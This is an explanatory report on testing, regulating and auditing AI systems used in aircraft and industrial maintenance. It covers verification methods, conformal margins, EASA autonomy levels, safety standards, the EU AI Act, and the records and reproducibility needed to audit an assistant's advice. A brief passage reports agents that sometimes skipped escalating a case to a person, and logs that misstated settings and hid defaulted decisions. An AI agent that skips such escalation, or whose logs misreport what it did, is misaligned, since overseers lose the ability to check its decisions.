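Engineers want to prove that the risk stays below 0.9 whenever the vibration and temperature readings both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A fast method finds the largest value of each term and adds them. The first term can reach 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and the second 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, for a total of 1.0, so the proof fails. But the two terms can't reach those values together, because one needs high vibration and low temperature and the other needs the reverse.

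An exact method treats the cases separately. When *v* is at least *t*, the second term is zero and the risk is at most 0.8. When *t* is greater, the formula reduces to *v*, which is at most 0.6. This proves that the risk never exceeds 0.8.

Each max operation can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰. Exact methods are therefore hard to apply to large networks, while fast ones may fail to prove things that are true. According to MLEAP, the properties engineers can prove are mostly local, such as that a small change in brightness will not alter the result for one picture. Proofs over the whole range of inputs are feasible only in some cases with few inputs. Most of the tools were still academic in 2024. MLEAP's favourable view of formal methods deserves a little caution because Numalis sells software for them, but the report states these limits openly.

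In maintenance, mathematical proof suits a forecasting model that uses readings from a few sensors. Engineers might prove, for example, that the model's predicted risk never falls when vibration rises. They can't prove that an image tool finds every crack, because nobody can define mathematically which images show one. A proof also applies only to the network and calculations that the engineers analysed, so they have to check that the version installed in the hangar behaves the same way.

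### Forecasts with a safety margin

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin for its next forecast. Suppose a model has predicted the lives of 99 pumps that were not in its training data and whose actual lives are known. For each pump, engineers subtract the actual life from the predicted life, then sort the results from lowest to highest. For a 95% guarantee, they take the 95th value, since 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. If that value is 22 flights and the model predicts that a new pump will last 80 flights, the engineers plan on 58.

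The new pump will last at least 58 flights with a probability of at least 95%, even if the model is poor, though a worse model needs a wider margin. The method works with networks of any size, whatever the distribution of their errors. But it assumes that the new pump is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. This assumption fails if the airline moves to a hotter region or changes supplier. It may also fail if the 99 pumps exclude those that technicians removed early, whose full lives are unknown.

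The guarantee is also an average over all pumps. If 90% of pumps work in mild climates and 10% in deserts, a margin that holds for every mild-climate pump but only half the desert pumps still achieves 95% overall. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for each group if they have enough data from both. Higher guarantees also need more data, with at least 999 pumps for 99.9% and 99,999 for 99.999%. Galibert and colleagues list conformal prediction among several techniques to use alongside generalisation bounds. This is sensible because it gives planners a valid margin for routine parts, but for rare failures it needs almost as much data as direct testing.

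### Unfamiliar inputs and refusing to answer

A system should detect inputs outside its operational design domain. Simple range checks catch an oil temperature of 900 degrees, but not an unusual combination of readings. Suppose two oil-temperature sensors normally agree, at anything from 70 to 100 degrees. Readings of 75 and 95 are both in range, but together they suggest a broken sensor. The Mahalanobis distance can detect this because it measures how far an input is from the average of the training data, taking into account how the readings usually vary together.

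In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to a neural network's internal representation of sensor data. They had data from 57 gas turbines but measurements of nitrogen oxide emissions from only one. They classed an input as unfamiliar if it lay further from the average than 99% of that turbine's training data.

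Distance alone was a poor guide to whether a prediction was reliable. Even for inputs that the distance check classed as familiar, the model's uncertainty range was almost eight times as wide on the other 56 turbines as on the measured one. Potts and colleagues therefore combined distance with other signals, including disagreement between several copies of the model. On those 56 turbines, the predictions that the combined system rated least reliable were on average slightly closer to the training data than the ones it rated most reliable. A distance check may miss a dangerous input, and a hidden crack that leaves every reading normal will look entirely familiar.

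A system that can estimate its own reliability can also abstain, passing a case to a person instead of answering. On the measured turbine, the average error fell from 0.202 for all predictions to 0.117 for the most confident half and 0.070 for the most confident tenth, so ranking predictions by confidence was useful there. It is unknown whether the ranking works on the other turbines, because nobody measured their emissions.

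Testers should track the outcomes of cases that the system declines to assess. Suppose an image tool abstains on 300 of 1,000 cracks and finds 99% of the other 700, missing 7. If inspectors find 90% of the 300, they miss another 30, for a total of 37. A vendor's figure of 99% would leave out those 30. The screen should also display "not assessed" whenever the tool abstains or crashes, so that nobody mistakes a missing result for a clean one.

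### Asking less of the model

Since testing can't show that a complex model almost never fails, it is safer to design the system so that a failure does less harm. Ordinary software can enforce fixed limits. In the gearbox case, a short program could reject any inspection scheduled after 9,220 flight hours, whatever the assistant recommends. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than a language model. The program has to take the limit from approved maintenance data and run where the assistant can't change it.

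The operator can also let the AI add inspections but not cancel or postpone them. If the model misses a crack, the scheduled inspection still takes place, and the aircraft is about as safe as it was without AI. This holds only if inspectors look as carefully as before, and the mammogram experiment gives reason to doubt that they will. The rule would prohibit the 50-hour deferral, so an operator that wants to allow such deferrals needs stronger evidence.

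Even extra inspections can be unsafe, because technicians can damage a sound gearbox by opening it. The work can also obscure later warnings, as the rotor-head replacement may have done on G-REDL.

An inspection reduces the overall risk only if it is less likely to cause an accident than to prevent one. Take the forecasting model whose 1,009 alerts included 9 real faults, a precision of 0.9%. Assume that opening the part reveals 90% of real faults, and that 5% of them would otherwise have caused an accident before the next scheduled inspection. The chance that one extra inspection prevents an accident is then

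0.009 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,500

If the work itself leads to an accident more often than that, acting on every alert makes the fleet less safe. The operator should normally start with a check that requires no disassembly, such as an oil sample. In the earlier example, a second test left about 8 real faults among 18 alerts, and opening only those 18 parts would prevent an accident about once in 50 inspections. The 90% and 5% are assumptions, and each operator would have to estimate its own figures.

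### A trial without authority

Before the system influences any decision, the operator can run it on live work and hide its output from the people who make the decisions. Inspectors work as usual, and engineers later compare the inspectors' findings with the system's. Such a trial shows three things that laboratory tests measure poorly: how often the system raises false alarms in daily use, how many inputs fall outside its domain, and what happens when a data link fails.

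It is much less useful for measuring misses. An airline that finds five relevant cracks a year would need almost six years to collect 29, and those would only be cracks that its inspectors had found. Engineers can learn about some of the cracks that inspectors missed by examining a sample of passed parts with a more sensitive method.

If the tool's output is hidden from the inspector, an aircraft could fly with a crack that the tool marked but the inspector missed. A separate engineer should therefore review any serious marks after the inspector has recorded a verdict and before the aircraft returns to service. Any confirmed crack that the inspector missed counts as evidence in the tool's favour.

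## What do aviation and industrial rules require?

The tests described so far are sound engineering, but the law explicitly requires few of them. In December 2026, a European airline that wanted to use software to look for cracks or plan inspections still had to follow rules written for manuals, test equipment and human inspectors. EASA had added guidance on machine learning and one set of proposed specifications, but neither was binding. Industrial plants had voluntary safety standards, and the EU AI law's requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply.

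### An old rule for a new inspection tool

European maintenance rules have no separate approval for an AI tool that inspects aircraft in a hangar. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA treats such a tool as test equipment and cites rule M.A.608. That rule required a maintenance organisation to calibrate its tools to an officially recognised standard and allowed it to replace the equipment named in the maintenance data with a verified equivalent. EASA concludes that AI equipment is permissible if the organisation can show the authority that the equipment detects damage equally well.

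M.A.608 was already out of date when EASA cited it. It belonged to Subpart F of Part-M, for organisations that maintain lighter aircraft, and approvals under that subpart expired in 2022. These organisations now follow CAO.A.050, which keeps the wording on verified equivalents. Organisations that maintain airliners follow 145.A.40, which requires them to use the tool the manufacturer specifies unless the authority has agreed to alternatives through a procedure in the organisation's manual. Both kinds of organisation must calibrate their test equipment. The old numbers can still confuse people because *NPA 2025-12 (B)* (2025), EASA's proposed changes to the continuing-airworthiness regulation, has entries for the neighbouring rules M.A.602 to M.A.604.

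EASA's argument holds under either successor. Similarly, the American rule for mechanics, 14 CFR 43.13, requires them to use any special test equipment the manufacturer recommends, or an equivalent acceptable to the FAA. None of these rules sets an acceptable miss rate or a minimum number of test cracks. The authority therefore has to decide whether a tool is "equivalent" if it finds more long cracks than an inspector but fewer short ones.

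### EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI applications into levels by how much of the decision and the action they take over. The right-hand column applies these levels to the gearbox deferral.

| Level | Division of work | Gearbox example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system gathers or analyses information | Shows the vibration trend beside the limit |
| 1B | The system supports a decision, and a person decides and acts | Recommends waiting 50 hours |
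| 2A | A person directs the decision, and the system carries it out | Changes the due date after the planner agrees |
| 2B | The system decides and acts while a person supervises | Changes the due date, and the planner can reverse it |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Manages due dates while someone monitors remotely |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | Manages due dates alone |

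EASA regards accountability as unchanged at Levels 1 and 2 because a person keeps full oversight. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for software that collects and analyses information without any link to decisions. A program that cleans up sensor data could affect a decision before the planner sees any data, for example by discarding a failing bearing's readings as noise, so it may not belong at Level 0, though a supplier might want to put it there.

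### What a developer would have to show

Engineers normally assure aircraft software by writing down what it must do and tracing each requirement to the code. This doesn't work for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from its training data. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the learning. The developer must show that the data are correct, complete and representative, that the model performs well enough on new data, and that it is robust in foreseeable conditions.

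The process applies to what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, which is the model and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. Including this software is sensible because if a program crops the edge off each photograph before the network receives it, the network can pass every test while the tool misses every crack near the edge.

EASA sets these objectives but does not prescribe how to meet them. Werner and colleagues note that regulators offer no guidelines on which tools and methods to use. MLEAP's difficulty in measuring data coverage suggests that some of the methods needed do not yet exist, and EASA concedes that current technology may fall short of some objectives. Where developers cannot explain a model well enough, EASA's framework allows them to address the remaining risk in other ways, such as by limiting how the system is used.

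EASA also restricts how critical an AI item may be. Aircraft designers give each item of hardware or software an assurance level, from A (a failure could contribute to a catastrophe) down to D (the effect would be minor). EASA will at first accept only levels C and D for models trained on labelled examples, and only level D for models trained on unlabelled data. Designers can sometimes justify a lower level for one item because another item guards against its failure, but EASA does not allow this inside an AI constituent.

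This limit could severely restrict gearbox monitoring. An anomaly detector trained on unlabelled recordings, as the one tried on G-REDL's data apparently was, could be used only for functions whose failure has minor effects. However, the assurance levels suit equipment built into an aircraft. Part-145, the European rules for maintenance organisations, has no procedure for assigning a level to a crack detector on a hangar trolley, so it is unclear how the limit would apply to such a detector.

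EASA's explainability objectives distinguish two audiences. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need detailed evidence of how the model works, which EASA calls development and post-operational explainability. End users need operational explainability, meaning information they can understand in time to act on it. EASA puts maintenance staff in the first group, as people who analyse what an aircraft's AI did in flight. But an inspector using an AI camera and a planner consulting an AI forecast are also end users, so they need both kinds.

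EASA defines explainability as the ability to provide "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results. The definition does not mention a faithfulness test, but an explanation that failed one would hardly count as reliable. EASA's guidance is more doubtful where it lists building the end user's trust as one reason for operational explanations. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that helping users notice when they should not trust the system is a better aim.

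### Corrosion inspections planned from an aircraft's history

Airlines usually inspect for corrosion at fixed intervals, which they occasionally adjust according to how much they find. EASA's first maintenance use case is a model that estimates the corrosion risk of each area of each aircraft. Its inputs include where the aircraft has flown, the temperature and rainfall there, de-icing fluids, pollution, cargo such as seafood, and findings on other aircraft. The continuing-airworthiness organisation could then inspect high-risk areas earlier and low-risk areas later.

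The form of the output affects the classification. A weekly status report would put the system at Level 1A, while a warning that an area had crossed an alert threshold could make it Level 1B. EASA chooses Level 1A for a system that suggests no action. EASA adds that the system could reach Level 3A if it scheduled inspections by itself, though planners would have to disregard practical matters such as hangar space.

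EASA is reassured that people can always overrule such a system, since they can reject an inspection it requests or carry out one it does not. Carrying out unrequested inspections is a weak safeguard, because a planner sees each request but needs some other reason to have technicians open a floor panel that the model has rated as dry. The existing limits on lengthening the interval of a safety-related task protect better, because they apply regardless of the software's AI level.

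EASA describes and classifies this system but does not work through learning assurance for it. The main difficulty would be the data. Suppose an airline has inspection histories for 200 areas on each of 60 aircraft, 12,000 in all, but only three aircraft fly from a humid coastal base. Their 600 histories would be weak evidence about the next aircraft sent there, because the three may share the same routes and washing schedule. The developer would have to collect more data from the coast or exclude coastal aircraft from the model's operational design domain.

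### Damage in thermographic images

In the second use case, an inspector warms a part, moves it to a cooler room and photographs it with an infrared camera. Water trapped in a honeycomb panel, or separated layers, change how the part stores and conducts heat, so the damaged area stands out in the image. The AI marks this area and classifies the damage by type and severity. It could also show earlier repairs and the largest damage allowed there, which the inspector currently looks up by hand.

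EASA puts this system at Level 1B because it helps the inspector choose among three verdicts: the part is sound, the damage is within limits, or the part needs repair or a closer inspection. The inspector still signs. EASA would restrict each version of the model to particular structures, materials and defects, just as inspectors qualify only for certain methods and structures. EASA expects the system to make results more consistent, particularly because much maintenance happens at night, when attention varies.

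EASA then compares training the model to calibrating an instrument, which is a risky comparison. Technicians calibrate an ultrasonic probe on a test piece with an artificial flaw that the manufacturer has defined. Similarly, EASA would have the maintenance organisation train the model on a data set that the aircraft manufacturer defines, then show that it classifies all the standard samples correctly.

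A probe responds to flaws according to well-understood physics, so its response to a few reference flaws is good evidence of how it will respond to others. But a network may have memorised its training samples, so a demonstration on them would have the same leakage problem as the bearing tests. EASA's own learning-assurance objectives rule this out by requiring evidence on new data. An organisation that follows the use case should therefore keep separate test pieces, with enough flaws for a detection trial like NASA's, and run the trial at each hangar that trains its own model.

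### Tools that people check and tools that people rely on

In its September 2026 paper, EASA proposes a way to decide how much evidence a tool needs. Tool qualification means showing that a tool can be relied on when its output will not be fully checked by other means. If someone fully and independently verifies the output, the tool may not need qualification. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

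Under DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, developers must qualify a tool if it removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. One example is a program that checks code for errors, because a fault in the program could let an error through unnoticed.

In the drone inspection, an inspector who checks only the 40 photographs that the tool marked has verified those marks but is relying on the tool for the other 1,960. The tool's output is fully verified, and the airline can avoid qualification, only if the inspector examines all 2,000.

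Similarly, a planner who traces each of the gearbox assistant's statements to the records has verified what it wrote, but not whether it left anything out. A second engineer who works through the case without seeing the recommendation comes much closer to full and independent verification.

EASA's distinction comes from a conference paper and is not a rule. In it, EASA says that each aviation domain should have its own risk-based filter for deciding which tools need qualification, but does not set one for maintenance. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. Until that work produces something more specific, maintenance organisations have a good principle but no qualification levels or required tests.

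### EASA's proposals

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set out general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, with guidance on how to comply. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes them as guidance on meeting the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover Level 1 and Level 2 AI trained on data. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA would initially limit how critical such systems may be, and would not let safety-related ones keep learning in service.

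AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months, but EASA's consultation list shows that it ran for four, until 10 March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that in September EASA had still not published its responses to the comments.

Even after adoption, general specifications would have little direct effect on maintenance organisations, because EASA's specifications are not binding by themselves. A maintenance organisation would have to meet them only once the rules governing it referred to them. EASA has promised a second proposal to apply the framework to each domain, and maintenance is part of the plan. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, lists the continuing-airworthiness regulation among those to amend, and both continuing-airworthiness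 and maintenance organisations among those affected.

EASA had planned the second proposal for 2026, but it was not on the agency's public consultation list on 2 December. The list had grown from 581 documents in July to 587, and none of the six additions concerned AI. EASA can also consult selected organisations without a public notice, so a draft may have circulated privately.

In June, EASA (2026) released a separate document, proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, and accepted comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts. There is now some draft guidance for a system that schedules corrosion inspections by itself. EASA expects the paper to inform later rules, but it creates no duties for airlines.

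EASA's guidance does not yet clearly cover language models. Issue 02 included them in the scope of EASA's wider AI plan but limited its own guidance to machine learning, mainly from labelled examples. EASA says Proposed Issue 03 completes the plan's technical scope, but its announcement of that issue does not mention language models. In September, EASA described them as an emerging technology for discussion.

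The general specifications could in principle cover a language-model assistant, because such models learn from data. But learning assurance would be very hard to demonstrate, because the developer must show that the training data suit a stated domain, such as the gearbox of one helicopter type. The company that trained a general-purpose model did not select its data for that purpose and may not disclose them. An airline could therefore test the assistant thoroughly and still be unable to show that its training data were suitable.

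### The American approach

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It is a plan with guiding principles, so it places no duties on airlines. The FAA wants to work within existing aviation rules, begin with lower-risk uses and learn from them before moving on. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with people. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes while in use and so needs a different kind of assurance.

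The FAA's older guidance on health monitoring is more useful to a maintenance planner. Its advisory circular on large helicopters, AC 29-2C, uses the term "credit" for approval for a monitoring system to add to, replace or intervene in accepted maintenance practice. An applicant must address the system's installation, the evidence for the credit and the instructions for keeping the system working. The more serious the consequences of an error, the more direct the evidence must be. Direct evidence can come from real faults in service or from tests on parts with deliberately introduced faults. Another circular, AC 43-218, explains how airlines can get a health-management programme authorised.

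In the gearbox case, a planner who checks vibration data needs credit only if they use it to postpone the inspection, because the monitoring system is then doing part of the inspection's job. The FAA wrote its helicopter guidance before modern machine learning, but the same principle applies whether the forecast comes from a fixed threshold or a neural network.

### Industrial standards and safety functions

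IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, covers functions that bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. At the refinery, a system that stops the compressor when vibration becomes dangerous performs a safety function, and the high-level switch at Buncefield should have performed one too. The standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it, though safety regulators often treat it as good practice.

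The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 2 means a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and SIL 3 means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Showing by testing alone that an AI system meets SIL 3 would take about 3,000 demands without a failure. The 2010 edition of the standard recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

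A maintenance adviser normally performs no safety function, but it can weaken one. Suppose the compressor's trip has hidden failures at a rate *λ* of one per million hours, and only a test can reveal them. For a simple single-channel trip tested every *T* hours, the average probability that it will fail when needed is about

*λT*/2

With a test every year (8,760 hours), the result is 0.0044, which is within SIL 2. If the plant tests every three years on the adviser's recommendation, the result rises to 0.0131, which is only SIL 1, even though the trip itself hasn't changed. The adviser's developer may not know about IEC 61508.

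ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes between AI that forms part of a safety function, AI that engineers use to develop one, and AI that is outside the function but can affect it indirectly. An AI adviser that influences test intervals most resembles the third kind. The report also considers whether existing safety standards can cover a given AI technique fully, only with additional measures, or not at all. It informs engineers but contains no requirements.

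The ISO/IEC 22440 project is meant to build on that report. It was still a draft in June 2026, when ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026) listed the draft's appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical software, also expected the aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 by the end of 2026. The 22440 appendix could help plants decide when a tool needs qualification, but an operator can't claim conformity with an unfinished standard.

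The EU Machinery Regulation is binding but applies only from 20 January 2027. It requires outside assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This wording plainly covers a component that keeps learning in use, but whether it covers a model that stays fixed after training is more debatable. The duties fall mainly on those who put machinery on the market. A refinery that buys forecasting software for a ten-year-old compressor is not selling a machine, though it could take on a manufacturer's duties if it modified the compressor substantially enough to create a new hazard.

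Nuclear regulators have so far published principles on AI. In 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators issued *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has, keep using established safety engineering, and plan for human factors and the system's whole life. Their advice creates no new requirements, but existing law still applies. US nuclear operators must assess and manage the added risk before carrying out maintenance, whether a person or a program proposed the work.

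The US rule on process safety, 29 CFR 1910.119, places similar duties on chemical plants and refineries. They must inspect critical equipment as often as manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice indicate, and more often if experience shows the need. If equipment is outside its acceptable limits, the employer must correct the problem before further use, or in a safe and timely manner while taking steps to keep the operation safe. An AI forecast could help justify running the hot bearing until the next shutdown, but it would not relieve the employer of this duty.

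### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and imposes its duties in stages. The most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems and include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed these requirements.

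| High-risk systems | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or water | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as those on lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act does not directly impose the duties in the table above on high-risk AI in certified aircraft products. Under Article 108, the EU must instead take those requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. EASA therefore presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act. An aircraft manufacturer's obligations will depend on those aviation rules, which the EU has yet to adopt.

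AI used on a power-station turbine could come under the Act earlier than AI used on an aircraft engine. If the AI protects the power-station turbine by shutting it down, it is probably a safety component in the supply of electricity, with duties from December 2027. It is less clear whether software that only advises engineers when to replace a bearing is a safety component. The Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, includes a component whose failure would endanger people or property, but a supplier could argue that advice an engineer must approve is not a component at all.

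An airline's maintenance-planning program is even less likely to be high-risk on safety grounds, because it is not part of an aircraft and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include air transport. It could still qualify as high-risk because the list does include employment systems that assign work based on people's behaviour or evaluate their performance. A program that also ranks technicians might therefore face strict duties for the ranking but not for scheduling gearbox inspections.

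### Advice that no certificate covers

Product certification applies to things that a company sells or installs. An aviation authority certifies a gearbox and its vibration sensors, and a manufacturer declares that a new compressor meets EU law. But an AI system that advises on maintenance may run on a supplier's server and change nothing on the machine until somebody acts on its advice. In that case, no product approval covers the step from the sensor reading to the decision.

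A model that is unregulated as an adviser can require certification if its role changes, even if its error rate stays the same. The FAA's credit guidance becomes relevant if an operator uses a helicopter's monitoring system to replace an inspection. If an aircraft manufacturer turns a model's results into new inspection limits, the manufacturer has to justify them under its design approval. If a refinery connects the forecast to the compressor's trip, the software becomes part of a safety function.

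Outside these cases, the law regulates the organisation that uses the AI. European continuing-airworthiness and maintenance organisations must have a management system that identifies hazards and manages their risks, and they plainly need to assess a new assistant that helps schedule inspections. The authority can then ask how the organisation tested the assistant, who may use it and what happens when it is wrong. No binding rule lists the evidence that an organisation must produce, so the rigour of this questioning depends on the inspector.

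A language-model assistant is harder to fit into this system than an AI camera. The camera replaces a known inspection method, so the authority can compare the two under the rule on equivalent equipment. The assistant takes no measurements, its answers do not count as maintenance data, and nobody signs them. If a technician uses a personal phone to ask a general chatbot about a hydraulic fault, the organisation may not know that there is a tool to assess. The technician must still follow the approved manual, and the certifying engineer must still be satisfied that the work was done properly, but meeting these duties would not reveal that the chatbot had led them both to the wrong component.

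## What must be recorded so that a decision can be audited?

Authorities and accident investigators depend on the organisation's records to find out how an AI assistant influenced a decision. Suppose the helicopter's gearbox inspection was due at 9,170 flight hours, and the planner accepted the assistant's advice to postpone it by 50 hours, the most the programme allows. At 9,215 hours, 45 hours after the inspection was due, technicians open the gearbox and find a bearing breaking up. An auditor then has to establish whether anyone could have known that the bearing was failing.

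### The deferral, record by record

The auditor works forward from the sensor readings to what the technicians found.

| Record | What it lets the auditor establish |
|---|---|
| Raw vibration data and the status of each sensor | Whether vibration was steady or a faulty sensor made it look so |
| Gearbox serial number, modifications and hours on that date | Whether the data came from this gearbox |
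| Revisions of the manual and maintenance programme | Whether the limit and the 50-hour allowance applied |
| Model version, settings and full prompt (standing instructions plus the planner's request) | Which system gave the advice, and whether the request suggested the answer |
| Passages that the search retrieved | Whether the model received the relevant evidence |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | Which records the assistant searched, and for which aircraft |
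| The answer and any stated uncertainty, as displayed | What the planner saw |
| Planner's name, checks, reasons and time of decision | Who decided, and on what grounds |
| Findings at the postponed inspection | Whether the gearbox was sound |

The record must include the retrieved passages, the model's answer and the planner's reasons, because an auditor who has only the final recommendation can't tell where a decision went wrong. For example, suppose an oil report listed a metal particle. If the report is missing from the retrieved passages, the search failed. If the report was retrieved but the answer doesn't mention the particle, the model left it out. If the answer does mention the particle, the auditor needs to know why the planner went ahead.

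Planners should write down their reasons when they make the decision, because memories change once a bearing has failed. The record should also show when the advice appeared and when the planner accepted it. A planner who accepted it after 20 seconds can't have read the oil report in between, though a gap of ten minutes proves little. The operator should also keep any written reasoning the model produced, but record it as part of the output rather than as an account of how the model reached its answer, since it may omit what decided that answer.

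Under EASA's machine learning guidance, recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts. The data should be enough to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs. Accident investigators should also be able to tell from the data when communication between the system and its user broke down, which may require recording what the user did at the workstation. EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder to one inside the AI system. These requirements are sensible for planning offices as well as cockpits.

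A maintenance log should store each request exactly as sent and each answer exactly as received, because even a detailed log can be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed runs of AI agents whose logs listed the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) as zero, although the software had never sent that setting to some of the models. The software also filled in a default decision when it could not find a valid one in a model's answer, and the logs did not show where it had done this.

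The record should also include the full text of each prompt and response. By default, the hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) keeps only a hash of each, a short code that no longer matches the text if anyone alters it. A hash can prove that a surviving document is the original, but nobody can recover a lost document from it. An operator needs both the text and the hashes, with the hashes stored where neither the planner nor the supplier can edit them.

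### Why the same request can give a different answer

An auditor can replay a decision by running the recorded request again and comparing the result with the record. The auditor can also change the inputs in that request to see how that affects the result. Both require the original model, which may no longer exist.

OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that the August 2025 version of GPT-5, along with any versions they had fine-tuned from it, would shut down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after its release. It also set 30 November as the end date for prompts stored on its service, so an operator that kept its only copy there could lose the instructions as well as the model. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access after a shutdown. Otherwise, an auditor cannot rerun a decision the model guided or calculate new feature attributions for it. Vinuesa and colleagues hope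 that explanations will make AI systems auditable, but that depends on someone saving the explanation or the model before the shutdown.

Even if the model still exists, running it again may give a different answer, because language models normally choose each token partly at random. At a temperature of zero they always choose the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

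The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A typical computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change the order of the model's additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

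Different hardware has a similar effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation.

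Switching between two 16-bit formats can also change a model's output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that it changed 49% to 100% of outputs, depending on the model and the test. For one model, 19% of answers to a set of mathematics problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse. An auditor who runs the gearbox assistant in the other format could therefore get an answer that contradicts the log, even with the right model and prompt.

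Engineers can largely solve the numerical problem if they control the server. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers using software that fixed the order of calculation, but in a separate speed test the software increased the run time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. That delay matters little for a few gearbox deferrals a day. An airline that rents a model through a supplier's service can't make this change itself.

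### The same decision by a different route

Khatchadourian measured how often agents act the same way when given the same case again, using invented cases from financial operations. One agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, handled 50 data errors three times each. It reached the same recorded decision all three times in 84% of cases, but it used the same set of tools all three times in only 56%, and in the same order in 26%.

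In one case, three runs on a trade with a negative price all ended with a decision to quarantine the record, but only the first called the tool that escalates the problem to a person. Likewise, three replays of the gearbox request could all recommend waiting even though only one had searched the oil records. Conversely, in three cases another model used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

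The percentages come from finance and from models that suppliers have since replaced, so they don't show how consistent a maintenance assistant would be. They also depend on the number of runs. Khatchadourian calculates that if an agent gives one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all match in 73% of cases (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all match in only 43%. A buyer who reads that a system is "consistent" therefore needs to know how many times the supplier ran it.

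Some evidence on reproducing outputs is more favourable. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) calls language models nearly deterministic and cites work in which more than 98% of tokens matched when researchers regenerated an output with fixed settings. However, its own test for prose accepts a character match of only 0.10. Outputs from different suppliers' models matched at 0.114 on average, so the test could easily miss a change of model.

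Models that return a choice instead of an essay appear more likely to give the same answer when asked again. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five such models on 50 comparisons, sending each comparison twice. Four models made the same choice both times on every comparison, and the fifth did so on 96% of them.

The result of an audit therefore depends on what the auditor compares. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, only 26.2% of a model's programs were identical in the two number formats, but 97.6% gave the same result when run. For the gearbox, the auditor should compare the recommendation, the records searched and the limits cited, and ignore differences in wording.

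*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) calls variation between runs "a hard blocker" in regulated work such as safety-critical inspection and aviation checklists. This is persuasive for an agent that carries out the checklist itself, since skipping a step could be dangerous. It is too strict for an assistant that only advises, because auditors can't replay an engineer's judgement either and have long relied on good records instead.

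### A repeatable answer can be wrong

Being able to reproduce an answer does not show that it is right. An assistant that uses last month's manual may give the same outdated limit every time it is asked, and an answer that nobody can reproduce may still be right. To find out whether the advice was right, the auditor has to trace its claims to their sources, as the planner should have done.

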